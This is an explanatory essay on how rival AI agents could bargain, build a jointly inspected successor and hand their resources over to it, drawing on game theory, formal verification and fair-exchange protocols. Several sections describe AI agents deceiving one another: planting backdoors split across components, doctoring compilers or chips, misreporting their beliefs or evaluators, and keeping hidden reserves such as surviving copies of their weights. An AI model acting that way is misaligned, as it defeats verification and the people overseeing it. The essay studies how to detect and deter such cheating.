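Gupta and colleagues consider distortions that keep an agent's ranking of outcomes but change how strongly it prefers one to another. In their example, two agents choose a point between 0 and 1. One loses the square of the distance from 0, the other loses the square of the distance from 1, and each loses 1 if they fail to agree. Both solutions give the midpoint. If the agent that prefers 0 instead reports a loss proportional to the distance, its ranking of the points stays the same, but the Nash solution moves to about 0.42.

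Their alternative is a mediator that asks each agent for its favourite point and the direction in which it would like to move from the current proposal, but not for its utilities. The mediator then adjusts the proposal, giving more influence to the agent whose favourite is further away. Agents can't affect this procedure by distorting their utilities, but they can still lie about their favourites. In the example, the procedure settles halfway between the two stated favourites, so an agent whose real favourite is 0.2 could move the result from 0.6 to 0.5 by claiming that its favourite is 0.

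### Threats and arms

An agent can also improve its terms by making disagreement worse for the other side. In the linear war example, A's share under the Nash solution is (100 + *d*A − *d*B)/2, where *d*A and *d*B are the disagreement payoffs, so A's share depends only on the difference between them. If A builds a device that would reduce A's payoff by 5 units and B's by 25 if the talks failed, the disagreement payoffs fall to 43 and 7, and A's share rises from 58 to 68 even though A never uses the device.

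*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) describes Nash's 1953 threat game, in which players choose what they would do if talks failed, knowing that the bargaining solution will use those choices as the disagreement point. These threats can differ from what the players would do in the base game, so a Nash equilibrium of the base game may be the wrong disagreement point for predicting a deal.

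Threats cost more when the parties have to pay for them in advance. Suppose that either party can spend 4 of the shared 100 units on weapons, which raises its chance of winning by 10 percentage points. If both arm, the odds go back to 60-40. War still destroys 20 units, and the parties divide what remains by the Nash solution. A's share comes first:

| | B does not arm | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A does not arm | 58, 42 | 48, 48 |
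| A arms | 63.2, 32.8 | 53.2, 38.8 |

Bargaining over how to end one conflict has created another Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each party does better by arming, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both arm than if neither does.

Slepnev answers that the parties can bargain before either arms. If both can predict that an arms race would end at 53.2 and 38.8, they can agree on a deal that gives each a bit more, because they keep the 8 units they would have spent on arming. For this to work, each must know how well the other could arm, which opaque agents can misreport, and the agreement must bind them before the weapons exist.

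Another option is a bargaining rule that gives threats less influence, although no rule can make a party accept less than it could get by fighting. In *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos model agents who make costly investments in "guns" that improve their threats but shrink what they can share. In their model, when the two sides are symmetric, both do best under the equal sacrifice solution, which gives threats the least influence of the rules compared. In a follow-up, *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, Nash bargaining always leads to some arming, while other rules can sustain peace without arming if the gains from trade are large enough. These results are a good reason for AI developers not to adopt Nash bargaining just because it is the best-known rule.

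*Surrogate goals* are an attempt to limit the damage done when threats are carried out. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless it leaves the local market. Bob could make his AI agent care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success, and if the agent refuses and she burns it, Bob loses nothing.

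Oesterheld and colleagues tested ways of building surrogate goals into language models, using 101 scenarios that each paired an ordinary threat with an equally costly surrogate one. Simply prompting the model to adopt the goal worked poorly. Fine-tuning and a three-step procedure worked about equally well, but the three-step procedure had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour. In that procedure, the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into the ordinary threat it replaces, and responds to the translation in a fresh context that doesn't mention surrogate goals. The fine-tuning experiments used GPT-3.5, which is now very old, so the comparison between methods may not hold for current models.

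The scheme works only if Alice believes that Bob's agent cares equally about both threats, which would be hard for an opaque agent to prove. A surrogate goal also leaves the threat as effective as before, so it would not stop A's device from winning those 10 extra units.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who is stronger

The timing of a handshake can matter as much as the bargaining rule. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers two great powers, one of which will dominate the other unless they make a deal. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1, and both have logarithmic utility. If each has an even chance of winning, each would accept a guaranteed 100 units in place of the gamble. Giving both that amount takes 200 units, which leaves a surplus of 9,800 for them to share.

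This surplus falls to about 60% of the total if one power has a 90% chance of winning, and to about 9% at 99%. Both powers would accept an even split only if each has at least roughly an 8% chance of winning. Forethought also proves that the expected surplus can only shrink as the parties learn more about who will win. The weaker side can offer the favourite enough of today's larger surplus to make it settle now, even though the favourite may hope to get better terms by waiting.

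The gain in this example comes entirely from risk aversion. An agent with linear utility would want about 5,000 units to give up an even chance of 10,000. Two such agents would gain almost nothing from a deal except avoiding the losses from conflict. If Alexander's paperclip AI values every paperclip equally, it has much less reason to hurry than a government would.

When more than two parties merge in stages, they also have to decide which gains to divide. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) models a series of binding agreements that may end with everyone in one coalition. It advises designers of software agents to have the agents divide the long-term gains from merging rather than the gains in each period. A merger that raises everyone's income today could still leave a party worse off later, for example if that party loses the chance of a better deal. Dividing long-term gains solves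 this problem, but other obstacles to a full merger remain if any member can leave at will. The paper therefore also recommends agreements that only a unanimous vote can end, and suggests that software agents could enforce them cheaply with deposits held in escrow.

### Parties with different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem requires the parties to have the same beliefs. Critch and Russell use an example about a cake to show that fixed weights can be inefficient when the parties' beliefs differ.

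Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake evenly, each gets a value of 20. If it instead gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects a value of 0.9 × 30 = 27. Given their own beliefs, both prefer this second policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

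No fixed weights can give both Alice and Bob at least 27. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot splits the cake whatever its colour. If it is above two thirds, Alice always gets everything, and if it is below one third, Bob does. At exactly one third or two thirds, the robot is indifferent between two divisions, but Critch and Russell show that one party still gets less than 27 even if the robot chooses favourably between them.

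Under their theorem, an efficient agent must instead, at each step, multiply each party's starting weight *w*ᵢ by the probability that this party had given to everything the agent has since observed. It must also use each party's own beliefs to judge what would be good for that party. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake turns out to be red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice now has nine times Bob's weight, so the robot gives her the whole cake. When the parties share the same beliefs, both weights change by the same factor, and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's formula.

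The proof uses a hypothetical agent that does not know which of two worlds it is in. One world works as Alice believes and only her utility counts there, while the other works as Bob believes and only his counts. A policy is efficient for Alice and Bob exactly when it is optimal for this agent, given suitable starting probabilities for the two worlds. The shifts in weight are the agent's revisions to these probabilities as evidence comes in.

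Small differences in forecasting can have large effects. Suppose that A and B start with equal weights, and that A gave a probability of 60%, and B of 50%, to each of 20 events that then happened. A ends up with about 38 times B's weight. A party that loses these implicit bets has a strong reason to leave the contract, and Critch and Russell recognise that the parties must remain willing to uphold it after the bets are settled.

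The bet also may not be a good deal. Alice and Bob's expected payoffs add up to 30 under the bet, whatever the true chance of a red cake, compared with 40 if they split the cake. Each expects to do better by betting only because each thinks the other is wrong about the odds. If they discussed their evidence and agreed on the odds, they would no longer both want the bet.

Critch and Russell assume that the parties have already had this discussion. The parties must have common knowledge of each other's prior beliefs (each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on) and still disagree after taking this into account. Critch and Russell call the assumption critical, and opaque agents are unlikely to meet it. Suppose that Bob claims to be 50% sure of a green cake when he is really 90% sure. With equal starting weights, he still gets the whole cake if it is green. But if it is red, his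 weight falls by less than if he had been honest, and the robot now splits the cake. By his true beliefs, Bob expects 29 instead of the 27 he would expect if he were honest, while Alice expects 18. Alice can work out her 18 in advance and would probably demand a larger starting weight, but she would be bargaining from a false claim.

The theorem appeared slightly earlier in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), under the heading "Two agents building a third". Critch wanted to make shared AI systems attractive enough that nations would build one together instead of racing to build their own. A policy that both sides expect to gain from could help, even if it needs better ways of establishing what each side believes.

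Dai doubts that the result has much bearing on *updateless* agents. Such an agent chooses the policy that looks best from its original standpoint and then follows it, rather than revising its beliefs and then choosing the best action. Dai suspects that updateless agents may already be "closed under merging", meaning that two of them could merge into another agent of the same kind, but calls this a quick impression that sets aside uncertainty about mathematical facts. The proof by Critch and Russell gives this suspicion some support. Judged before anyone sees the cake, the bet maximises an ordinary sum with fixed equal weights, because it is worth 27 to each party and the even split is worth only 20. An updateless successor could adopt that policy without shifting any weights later. But the red cake would still go to Alice, and the successor's designers would still need to know what both parties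 really believed.

### Agents without an explicit utility function

All of this assumes that each party has a utility function to contribute. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objects that even if advanced AIs behave as though maximising utility, the function may be encoded in a neural network in a form that is hard to write down. A questioner in *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* concludes that, if so, talking about AIs merging their utility functions may be no more helpful than talking about humans merging theirs.

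Dai replies to Ngo that nobody needs to write the function down. The AIs could isolate the parts of their networks that evaluate outcomes, and build a successor that maximises a weighted average of the two outputs. Dai concedes that the parties would probably have to look inside these parts to set the weights. That follows from the problem of scale, since an evaluator that gives scores ten times as high has ten times the influence. If a network's evaluation of outcomes could not be separated from the rest of it, Dai expects that AIs with separable goals would outcompete it, because they could merge and so coordinate better.

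This reply depends on several conditions. A trained network must contain something that works as an evaluator, even for outcomes far from anything in its training. The other party must be able to tell that it has received the real evaluator and not one made to secure a better deal in the negotiations. The competitive argument also requires that AIs with separable goals be nearly as capable as other AIs, and that competition last long enough for separable goals to matter. Developers can already use people's comparisons to train a separate model that scores outcomes, but that model captures those people's preferences, which may differ from what the AI trained with it pursues.

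Dai has another answer that does not depend on finding an evaluator. AIs could negotiate and build a successor whose values are a compromise between their own, perhaps a little as human parents do when they raise a child together. Dai expects this to be much easier for AIs than anything comparable is for humans. Dai also thinks self-improving AIs will probably acquire explicit goals over time, which would protect them from manipulation and gradual changes in their values. AIs with simple goals, such as making paperclips, would have an advantage either way.

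Gupta and colleagues propose a procedure that shows how part of such a negotiation might work. A mediator can estimate the direction an agent favours just by asking repeatedly whether it prefers a new proposal to the current one. An agent could answer without an explicit utility function, provided its answers were consistent. But their guarantee that the procedure reaches a compromise applies only when the options vary smoothly and each party's dissatisfaction rises ever more steeply away from its favourite. The procedure might suit a division of computing power, but a document describing a successor's character is a much harder case, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a rule.

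After negotiating a description of the successor's values, the parties also have to turn it into an agent. They need a training method that reliably produces those values, even in situations neither party thought to discuss, and a way to check that it worked. Checking is harder than with a weighted sum, where they could compare the successor's choices with a formula, because both parties could sincerely accept the same description and still expect different things from it.

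## Building a successor that both sides can inspect

Even if A and B sincerely agree on a successor's goals, each may worry that the other will secretly add something else. They need a building process that lets both see everything that goes into the successor, and a design simple enough for both to understand.

### The construction procedure

Slepnev sketched a merger in four steps: the AIs bargain over a design, build it somewhere both can watch, gradually transfer their resources to it, and shut down. The building itself has at least five stages:

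1. The parties write a specification of what the successor must do and must never do.
2. They agree on hardware and tools. The tools include the compiler, which turns readable source code into instructions for a processor. A doctored compiler could add instructions that appear nowhere in the source.
3. They build the successor while both watch, and each keeps its own record of every input, command and result.
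4. They inspect the finished successor, and each computes a *hash* of it, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes.
5. They switch it on only if both consent and the fingerprint still matches.

Software companies already do much of this to protect themselves from sabotage. SUSE's *SBP SLSA4*, a guide to one security framework, describes two-person review of source code, build environments that outsiders cannot influence, and detailed records of where each product came from. But a company can usually assume its two reviewers are on the same side, whereas here each reviewer works for one of the rivals, so B's signature doesn't reassure A.

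Both parties also have to inspect the whole system. A participant in an early online discussion of these ideas objected to random spot checks because parts that look harmless on their own can form a backdoor together. Suppose a successor has 100 parts and B has split a hidden function between two. If A examines ten parts at random, it has about a 0.9% chance of picking both, and it would still have to notice what they do together.

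### Freeman's replacement proof

Tim Freeman, who also wrote on the SL4 mailing list, proposed joint construction as a way for one agent to prove which program it runs. Suppose A wants to convince B that it runs a program S. A and B watch a new machine, A′, being built and see that it runs S. A then gives A′ all its resources and shuts down. B never has to examine the old A, because from then on it deals only with A′.

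Examining the old machine would be much harder. B could attach a debugger to A's processor and read its memory, but A might have rigged the connection to show a different program, or might swap programs after B leaves. A could also have altered itself and kept a sealed copy of its original version to answer B's questions. Building a new machine avoids these tricks if nobody tampered with the components beforehand. The agents may need to watch the chips being made as well as the machine being assembled, or rely on secure hardware from someone else.

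Dai pointed out that the same process produces a merger if S is a program both agents have agreed on and B also shuts down and hands over its resources. One critic replied that merging adds nothing, because A and B could each hand over to a verified copy of itself that differs only in having a tamper-proof procedure for making agreements. Dai thought a single machine was easier to reason about, because two separate ones must also recognise each other and stay coordinated.

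Freeman's method lets B see all of S, so if S is A's own mind, B may learn A's secrets and weaknesses. If that mind is a trained network, B still can't predict what it will do. A could avoid both problems by making S a new, simpler program that represents A's interests. How much B can then learn from inspecting S depends on what kind of program it is.

### A program with machine-checked proofs

In *formal verification*, engineers specify in a mathematical language what a program must do, then prove that the code always does it. Kleppmann (2025) notes in *Prediction* that such a proof covers even unusual cases that nobody thought to test.

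*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes to control advanced AI with *proof-carrying code*, software that comes with a proof that running it will satisfy a stated specification. To produce it, someone has to find a suitable algorithm, write the specification and the code, and prove that the code meets the specification. Finding the proof can be extremely hard, since the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, but checking one is easy. The paper mentions a checker for the Metamath proof language that has only 300 lines of Python. A and B could each write their own checker, so neither would have to trust whoever found the proof.

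Until recently, people had to do most of the work of producing formal proofs. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists the 2005 formal proof of the four-colour theorem as a landmark. The proof, which shows that four colours are enough for any flat map, took about 60,000 lines. Tegmark and Omohundro say that building seL4, the core of an operating system, and proving its properties took "gargantuan effort".

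AI is making formal verification much easier. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark reports that when people supplied the code and the computer only had to prove it correct, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year. When people supplied only the specification and AI wrote both the code and the proof, it succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny (a language designed for verification), 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Models have become much better at mathematics since then, so these figures are probably too low for current systems. Kleppmann predicts that AI will bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering after decades on the fringe. A failed attempt also does little harm to A and B beyond some lost time, because a sound checker won't accept code without a valid proof.

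The proof does not show that the specification captures what the parties meant. Suppose A and B require that their accounts never differ by more than one unit. A program that destroys everything in both accounts meets this requirement, and the proof that it does would be valid. If they add a rule against destroying funds, the program could still lend everything to a stranger for a thousand years. They can add more rules, but only for the cases they think of.

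The proof also depends on a model of the hardware and of the world in which the program acts. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely enough to set firm limits on what AI does. Their claim is plausible for a limit on payments, which the program can count, but much less plausible for a requirement to treat both parties fairly in unforeseen circumstances, because someone would have to define fairness in terms of things the program can measure.

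A and B would also need to be careful with the proof software. In the online discussion *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, one Lean user describes writing the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible, so that any errors in them are honest mistakes. The user also searches AI-written files for custom elaborators, which are pieces of code that change how Lean interprets what it reads, but had not yet seen an AI try this. A and B would have more reason to worry, since whichever of them supplies a proof may benefit from a misleading one. They could at least run every proof through two independently written checkers.

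### A network that both sides can train again

If the successor has to be a neural network, the parties can check how it was made even though they can't read it. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, argues that this is the only kind of audit possible for a model with a trillion parameters. The idea comes from *reproducible builds* in free software, where anyone who starts from the same source code and tools gets the same program, bit for bit. Users can then detect a compromised build server by repeating the build themselves.

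To do the same for a successor, A and B would agree on the training data, the code and the random seed (the number that starts the sequence of random choices made in training). Each would train its own copy, and they would compare fingerprints. Neither side should pick the seed alone, because that side could try several in private and submit its favourite. They could create the seed by combining a secret number from each side once everything else is fixed.

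Hatta's list of what has to match in practice also includes training settings, software versions, hardware, and the random numbers actually drawn, which depend partly on how the work is scheduled across many machines. Hardware matters because computers round their results, so two machines that add the same numbers in a different order can end up with different weights. For example, in a common 32-bit number format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1.

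Hatta considers exact reproduction difficult but not impossible. He describes a method by Chen and colleagues that records the sources of randomness and replays them, which reproduced six open-source models and one commercial model exactly. According to the official guidance for PyTorch, a widely used training library, developers can make training repeatable on a given platform and software release, but generally not between ordinary processors and graphics chips. For large language models, the cost of retraining is another obstacle. If A and B each train a full copy, they at least double the bill.

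They could save money by repeating only part of the run. Suppose A saves the weights at the end of each of 1,000 segments, and B repeats 100 segments chosen at random. B has about an 88% chance of catching A if A tampered with 20 segments, but only a 10% chance if A tampered with one. Partial checks are a poor defence against a cheat who tampers with only a few segments. Saved weights are more useful when two complete runs disagree. The parties can compare the weights at the halfway point, then halfway through the part that contains the first mismatch, and so on, until they find that mismatch after about ten comparisons.

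Matching fingerprints show that the agreed inputs produced these weights, but not what the network will do. Trained models can contain behaviour that inspection misses, and an exact repeat of the training would reproduce it. Unlike with a verified program, nobody has proved that the network follows even the written rules, so the parties can only test it on examples and hope that it behaves the same way elsewhere.

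### A narrow mechanism

A successor need not be intelligent. It could be an escrow device that holds a deposit from each party, pays out under the agreed terms if both deposits arrive before a deadline, and otherwise returns them. The device needs to track four yes-or-no facts: whether A has paid, whether B has paid, whether the deadline has passed, and whether it has already released the money. These facts have only 16 combinations, so both parties can check the device's response to each by hand.

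This kind of checking quickly becomes impossible as a system grows. Leskelä points out that the worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, yet after years of effort researchers still mostly don't understand how they work together. Even if each neuron could only be on or off, there would be more than 10⁹⁰ combinations.

When A and B use a narrow mechanism, such as an escrow device, their doubts are mostly about things outside it. Suppose a parent and child agree to lock a game console in a safe until Sunday. The parent can inspect the safe to confirm that it will stay shut, but not that the child has no other console. Similarly, A and B can verify the escrow device completely and still not know whether it holds everything that matters. The device may also depend on reports it can't check, such as a report that goods arrived in working order, and it can handle only the situations its designers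 listed.

### Does opacity return in the successor?

A successor that manages everything A and B own would probably have to be about as capable as they are, and perhaps as hard to read. Even if A and B were more intelligent than the successor, that might not help them much in inspecting it. Leskelä observes that no human could predict a salamander's next action from a snapshot of its brain. If the same is true of successors, A and B would replace two opaque agents with one that neither understands. Dai expected the original AIs to verify, while building the successor, that it would pursue the agreed goal, but they may have no way to do so for a successor of this kind.

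The most practical reply is to give the successor less to do. In a later online discussion, one participant argued that it shouldn't matter whether agents are inscrutable, because they can build legible representatives to deal with each other. But a simple representative will miss some of the gains. In the earlier 100-round game, a full successor was worth 200(1 − *p*) − 6 to A, where *p* was the chance that it passed inspection and secretly served B. Suppose a narrow mechanism can handle 80 rounds, both players defect in the other 20, and inspecting the mechanism completely reduces A's payoff by 1. A then gets 160 + 20 − 1 = 179. The full successor is better only if *p* is below 7.5%, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that about a large network today.

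Another reply is that capable AIs could design minds that are easier to read. Leskelä suggests that they might eventually understand intelligence well enough to rebuild themselves in a compact form, partly because readable agents could make more deals. Early systems would then be bad at making credible commitments, and later ones much better. A jointly built successor has an advantage over an existing agent that redesigns itself. It has no unreadable original, so nobody has to show that it behaves like one.

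Such a design might be less capable, though. Some interpretability researchers argue that many models can fit the same data about equally well, so at least one is likely to be simple enough to understand. Leskelä doubts that this holds for general intelligence, especially when agents compete and computing power is costly. Splitting the successor into modules that are each simple enough to inspect might help somewhat, but Leskelä warns that an agent could use trustworthy modules in underhanded ways.

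AI-assisted proof is a third option. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people eventually deploy with proofs will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of networks are too messy to verify. Networks would instead discover useful algorithms, and other AI tools would turn these into ordinary code with proofs. AI can already write verified programs for tasks that people can specify. But to extract what a trained network has learned, the tools would have to work out how the network operates, and no general method for that exists yet. There is also no formal specification for "manage our affairs well", so even unlimited skill at finding proofs would not be enough.

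For now, the objection holds for general-purpose successors but not for narrow ones. Many designs will probably fall in between, using a small verified program to limit what an opaque network can do. For example, the Airlock of Ciliberto and colleagues blocks any action that lacks a proof. A and B would still have to trust the network's choices within those limits.

### When one side understands more than the other

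The parties may also differ in how well they can inspect the successor. Leskelä expects AIs with different histories and specialities to differ in competence, and notes that even a blind spot in one area could make it worthwhile for one agent to hide its intentions from another. If B is much more capable, A could watch every stage of construction without understanding what B has added.

Proofs can narrow this gap because a weak agent can check a proof that only a strong agent could find. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* suggests using formal verification when agents that both cooperate and compete share code. It starts from the film scene in which Neo learns kung fu by having it loaded into his brain. Anyone in Neo's position would want proof that the upload contains only kung fu. Similarly, A could accept a component it could never have written if B attaches a proof and A understands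 the statement being proved. Understanding the statement is the difficult part, because B could draft a specification with a loophole that A can't spot. It would be safer for A to write the specification, or at least to veto any clause it can't explain, even if this makes the successor less useful.

For hardware, A can ask B for ten identical chips, choose nine at random to take apart, and use the tenth. If B doctored only one chip, that chip has a 10% chance of ending up in the successor. If B doctored two or more, A will take apart at least one of them. But this helps only if A can recognise a doctored chip.

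Unequal ability to inspect can also ruin an honest deal. Suppose A and B are considering a full successor for the 100-round game, and each can get 170 by trading instead. B inspects well and puts the chance of hidden bias against it at 1%, so it expects 192. A inspects badly and puts its own risk at 20%, so it expects 154 and refuses. B could pay A 20 to agree, which would leave A expecting 174 and B 172. But B would make the same offer if it had rigged the successor, so the offer shouldn't reassure A. Proposing a simpler design that A can inspect properly would be more convincing, because a dishonest B would lose its chance to cheat. An honest B would still lose some efficiency.

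### Signs that construction has gone wrong

All the signs below can have innocent causes, and a careful cheat might leave none of them. But each is a good reason to delay switching on the successor, because until then both parties can still withdraw and keep their resources.

| Sign | Possible innocent cause | What the parties can do |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated training runs give different weights | Different chips, software versions or scheduling | Find the first mismatch and repeat that segment on identical machines |
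| Only one side can explain a component | Specialist knowledge | Ask for a proof or a simpler part, or leave the component out |
| A component is much larger than its job requires | Reused general-purpose code | Remove the unused functions and inspect it again |
| A proof passes one checker and fails another | A bug in one checker | Stop until both sides understand the disagreement |
| The two sides' construction records differ | Faulty logging | Rebuild from the last point at which the records agree |
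| One side insists on supplying a part and refuses substitutes | Scarce supply | Buy the part from a supplier chosen at random |
| One side asks for a late change to the specification | A real oversight | Reopen the negotiation and redo every proof that the change affects |
| The fingerprint changes after inspection | A late repair | Inspect the whole successor again |

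## Transferring resources to the successor

Once both parties are satisfied with the successor, they have to give it control of their resources, and each would prefer the other to go first. Suppose A and B own 100 units each. A unit is worth 1 to its owner but produces 1.4 under the successor's control, because neither side has to guard it against the other. The successor divides its output evenly between the two parties' goals. If both hand over everything, each gets 140. If neither does, each keeps 100. If only A does, A gets 70 and B gets 170, because B keeps its own 100 and still receives half the output from A's resources. The handover is therefore another Prisoner's Dilemma, even though the successor works perfectly.

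In Dai's construction service, A could safely transfer first because the machine would defect if B's resources never arrived. A real successor could follow a similar rule and hold A's resources for A alone until B's resources arrive. But it would then have to be able to return A's resources in full and tell whether B has handed over everything.

### Why two parties can't do it alone

Computer scientists call the underlying problem *fair exchange*. *Fair Exchange*, by Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, sets three requirements for a procedure that solves it. If both sides follow the procedure and want the exchange, each gets the item it asked for. A side that follows the procedure always finishes, with the exchange either completed or cancelled. If one side cheats, the honest side loses nothing valuable.

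Suppose A and B each sign an order that places their own assets under the successor, and want to swap orders so that each can file the other's. Even and Yacobi proved in 1980 that two parties who distrust each other can't make such a swap fair by themselves. The orders travel as messages, so one party must be the first to hold a usable one. If that party is B, it can stop replying and leave A without a usable order. Adding more rounds of messages only changes when this can happen. A may not even know that B has cheated, since on an ordinary network a party that has stopped replying looks the same as one whose message is late. A synchronous network, where delays have a known limit, would remove that uncertainty, but Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that fair exchange remains impossible there unless the network includes an identified participant that everyone trusts in advance.

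The 1980 result applies only when a single message takes the recipient from knowing nothing about a signature to being able to compute all of it, as *A Randomized Protocol for Signing Contracts* (Even, Goldreich and Lempel, 1985) states. In that paper's protocol, the parties avoid such a message by revealing secret keys one bit at a time. If B stops one bit ahead, A needs about twice as long as B to find the missing bits by trial and error.

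B could also send false bits, but the protocol makes this likely to be caught. Each party prepares many pairs of keys, and the other party needs both keys from any one pair. Before either party reveals any bits, each receives one key from every pair the other prepared, by a method that hides from the sender which key arrived. To leave A without a usable pair, B would have to falsify one key in every pair without ever choosing a key A already holds. With 20 pairs, B's chance of succeeding is about one in a million.

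The protocol assumes that the two sides have roughly equal computing power, but two AIs may not. If B has 1,000 times as much as A, B can stop the exchange when it would need an hour to find the missing bits. A would then need 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Pagnia and colleagues add that neither side knows whether the other will bother to finish an interrupted exchange.

Swapping secrets also doesn't transfer control, because B can reveal the password to a data centre and keep using it. To shut B out, the successor has to change the password or the locks. That works for an account or a building, but the successor can't make B forget the contents of a file.

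### Escrow, and a third party on call

The simplest remedy is escrow, in which both parties send their items to a trusted third party that checks them and then releases both. According to Pagnia and colleagues, trusting a third party requires knowing which procedure it runs, and people can only learn this through detailed code inspection and secure hardware. A and B already did this work when they built the successor, so it may be suitable to hold the deposits. If they are less confident in their inspection of the successor, they could use a much simpler escrow device instead. Either one must keep reliable records and eventually respond after a crash, or one side's resources could get stuck.

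Checking the deposits is harder than holding them, especially when a party has promised "high performance" rather than a payment. Letting each party supply its own test is risky. Pagnia and colleagues describe a test that sends the other side's item to the test's author and then reports that the item failed, so the exchange is cancelled but the cheat keeps the item. They suggest using standard tests, scanning each test's code, or running the tests in a sealed environment that blocks outgoing messages.

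A third party need not take part in every exchange. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner designed an "optimistic" protocol for swapping digital signatures, in which the third party acts only if a player cheats or crashes. Either player can force a fair and timely ending without the other's help. Pagnia and colleagues set out a related procedure for a sale:

1. The seller encrypts the goods with a random key, locks that key so that only the third party can open it, and sends both to the buyer.
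2. The buyer checks the seller's signature and pays.
3. The seller sends the key.
4. If the key doesn't arrive, the buyer takes the locked copy to the third party, which opens it once it has the payment.

If the seller locked away a useless key, the third party can prove who cheated but can't produce the goods. It can still restore fairness if it can reverse the payment. Pagnia and colleagues therefore advise the owner of a reversible item to send it first. For A and B, this probably means transferring money first, then computing hardware, then trade secrets, which nobody can take back.

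### Transfer in small steps

Slepnev's sketch of a merger had the AIs transfer their resources gradually, which limits what either can lose at once. Suppose A and B use ten steps, and in each step A hands over 10 units and then B does the same. Each party gains 4 units from a completed step. If B stops after A's transfer, B ends up 3 units better off than if it had completed the step, because it keeps 10 units that would have returned only 7 to it. A loses 3 units on that step, compared with 30 if it had handed over everything at once.

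| Step at which B stops | B saves | B gives up in later steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 36 |
| 5 | 3 | 20 |
| 9 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 3 | 0 |

B has a good reason to continue until the tenth step, when it has no later gains to lose. A can predict that B will stop there, so A won't make its own tenth transfer. The ninth step then becomes the last one, and the same reasoning applies to it and to each earlier step, so two parties who both reason this way never start.

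Adding a small deposit to the small steps fixes this. If B places 4 units in escrow and loses them by stopping early, then stopping at the last step saves B 3 units but forfeits 4. Without steps, the deposit would have to be more than 30 units.

Another option is to have no last step. Suppose that at each step the parties hand over half of what they have left, so 50 units, then 25, then 12.5. If B stops at a step of *s* units, it saves 0.3*s* but loses the 0.4*s* it would have gained by completing the later transfers, which also total *s* units, so B always does better by continuing. Real resources can't be halved forever, because eventually what remains is indivisible, such as the last data centre or the authority to launch a weapon. If both sides know when that will happen, they have a last step again. Pagnia and colleagues note that gradual exchange needs parts of nearly equal value, and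 that indivisible items need some other method.

### Hidden reserves

A party can complete every step and still cheat by keeping a *hidden reserve*, which is anything it holds back while claiming to have handed over everything. An undeclared data centre uses power and leaves purchase records, but a surviving copy of the old agent is harder to find because it can sit unused on a disk until the inspectors leave. B could also have made arrangements before monitoring began, for example by paying a contractor to act on a certain date or planting a backdoor in software the successor will depend on, so B may have nothing left for inspectors to find.

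Leskelä warns that such preparations would take considerable effort to rule out. Even a far more capable inspector would probably have to rely partly on the agent's history, small inconsistencies in its behaviour and other traces it had failed to hide.

Whether hiding pays depends on the chance of detection. Suppose an honest party gains 20 from the deal, successful hiding adds 25, and detection ends the deal with nothing for the cheat. If the chance of detection is *d*, hiding earns an average of 45(1 − *d*). This is more than 20 whenever *d* is below about 56%, so an inspection that catches half of all cheats would not deter anyone who cares only about the average. Changing the terms of the deal moves this threshold:

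| Terms | Hiding pays if the chance of detection is below |
|---|---|
| As above | 56% |
| The deal is worth 40 to an honest party | 38% |
| A detected cheat also forfeits a deposit of 30 | 33% |
| Inspectors wrongly accuse an honest party 10% of the time | 60% |

False accusations make hiding more attractive because they reduce what honest parties gain. A more suspicious inspector therefore has to catch enough additional cheaters to offset the effect of punishing honest parties.

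It is easier to deter B from hiding large reserves than small ones. If B needs five secret sites, and inspectors have a 20% chance of finding each, they have a 67% chance of finding at least one, which is enough to make hiding not worth the risk. If B needs only one site, the chance is 20%. A copy of an agent's weights easily fits in one site, although B would still need computing power to run it.

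The calculation also assumes that detection comes in time to cancel the deal. If A has already shut down, only the successor can respond, so the parties should give it the duty and the means to keep looking.

### Full or partial transfer

In a *full transfer*, the successor takes all of A and B's resources, and A and B shut down. In a *partial transfer*, the successor controls only the resources the deal concerns, and A and B keep operating with the rest.

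A full transfer leaves A with no fallback if the successor turns out to serve B. It also makes any reserve a breach, so inspectors have to search everywhere. With a partial transfer, A and B may openly keep reserves, and inspectors only have to account for the resources in the deal. But A and B still have to spend resources guarding what they keep, and they can use it against each other or the successor. If B keeps an army, a successor that controls only a shared bank account can't stop B from using that army.

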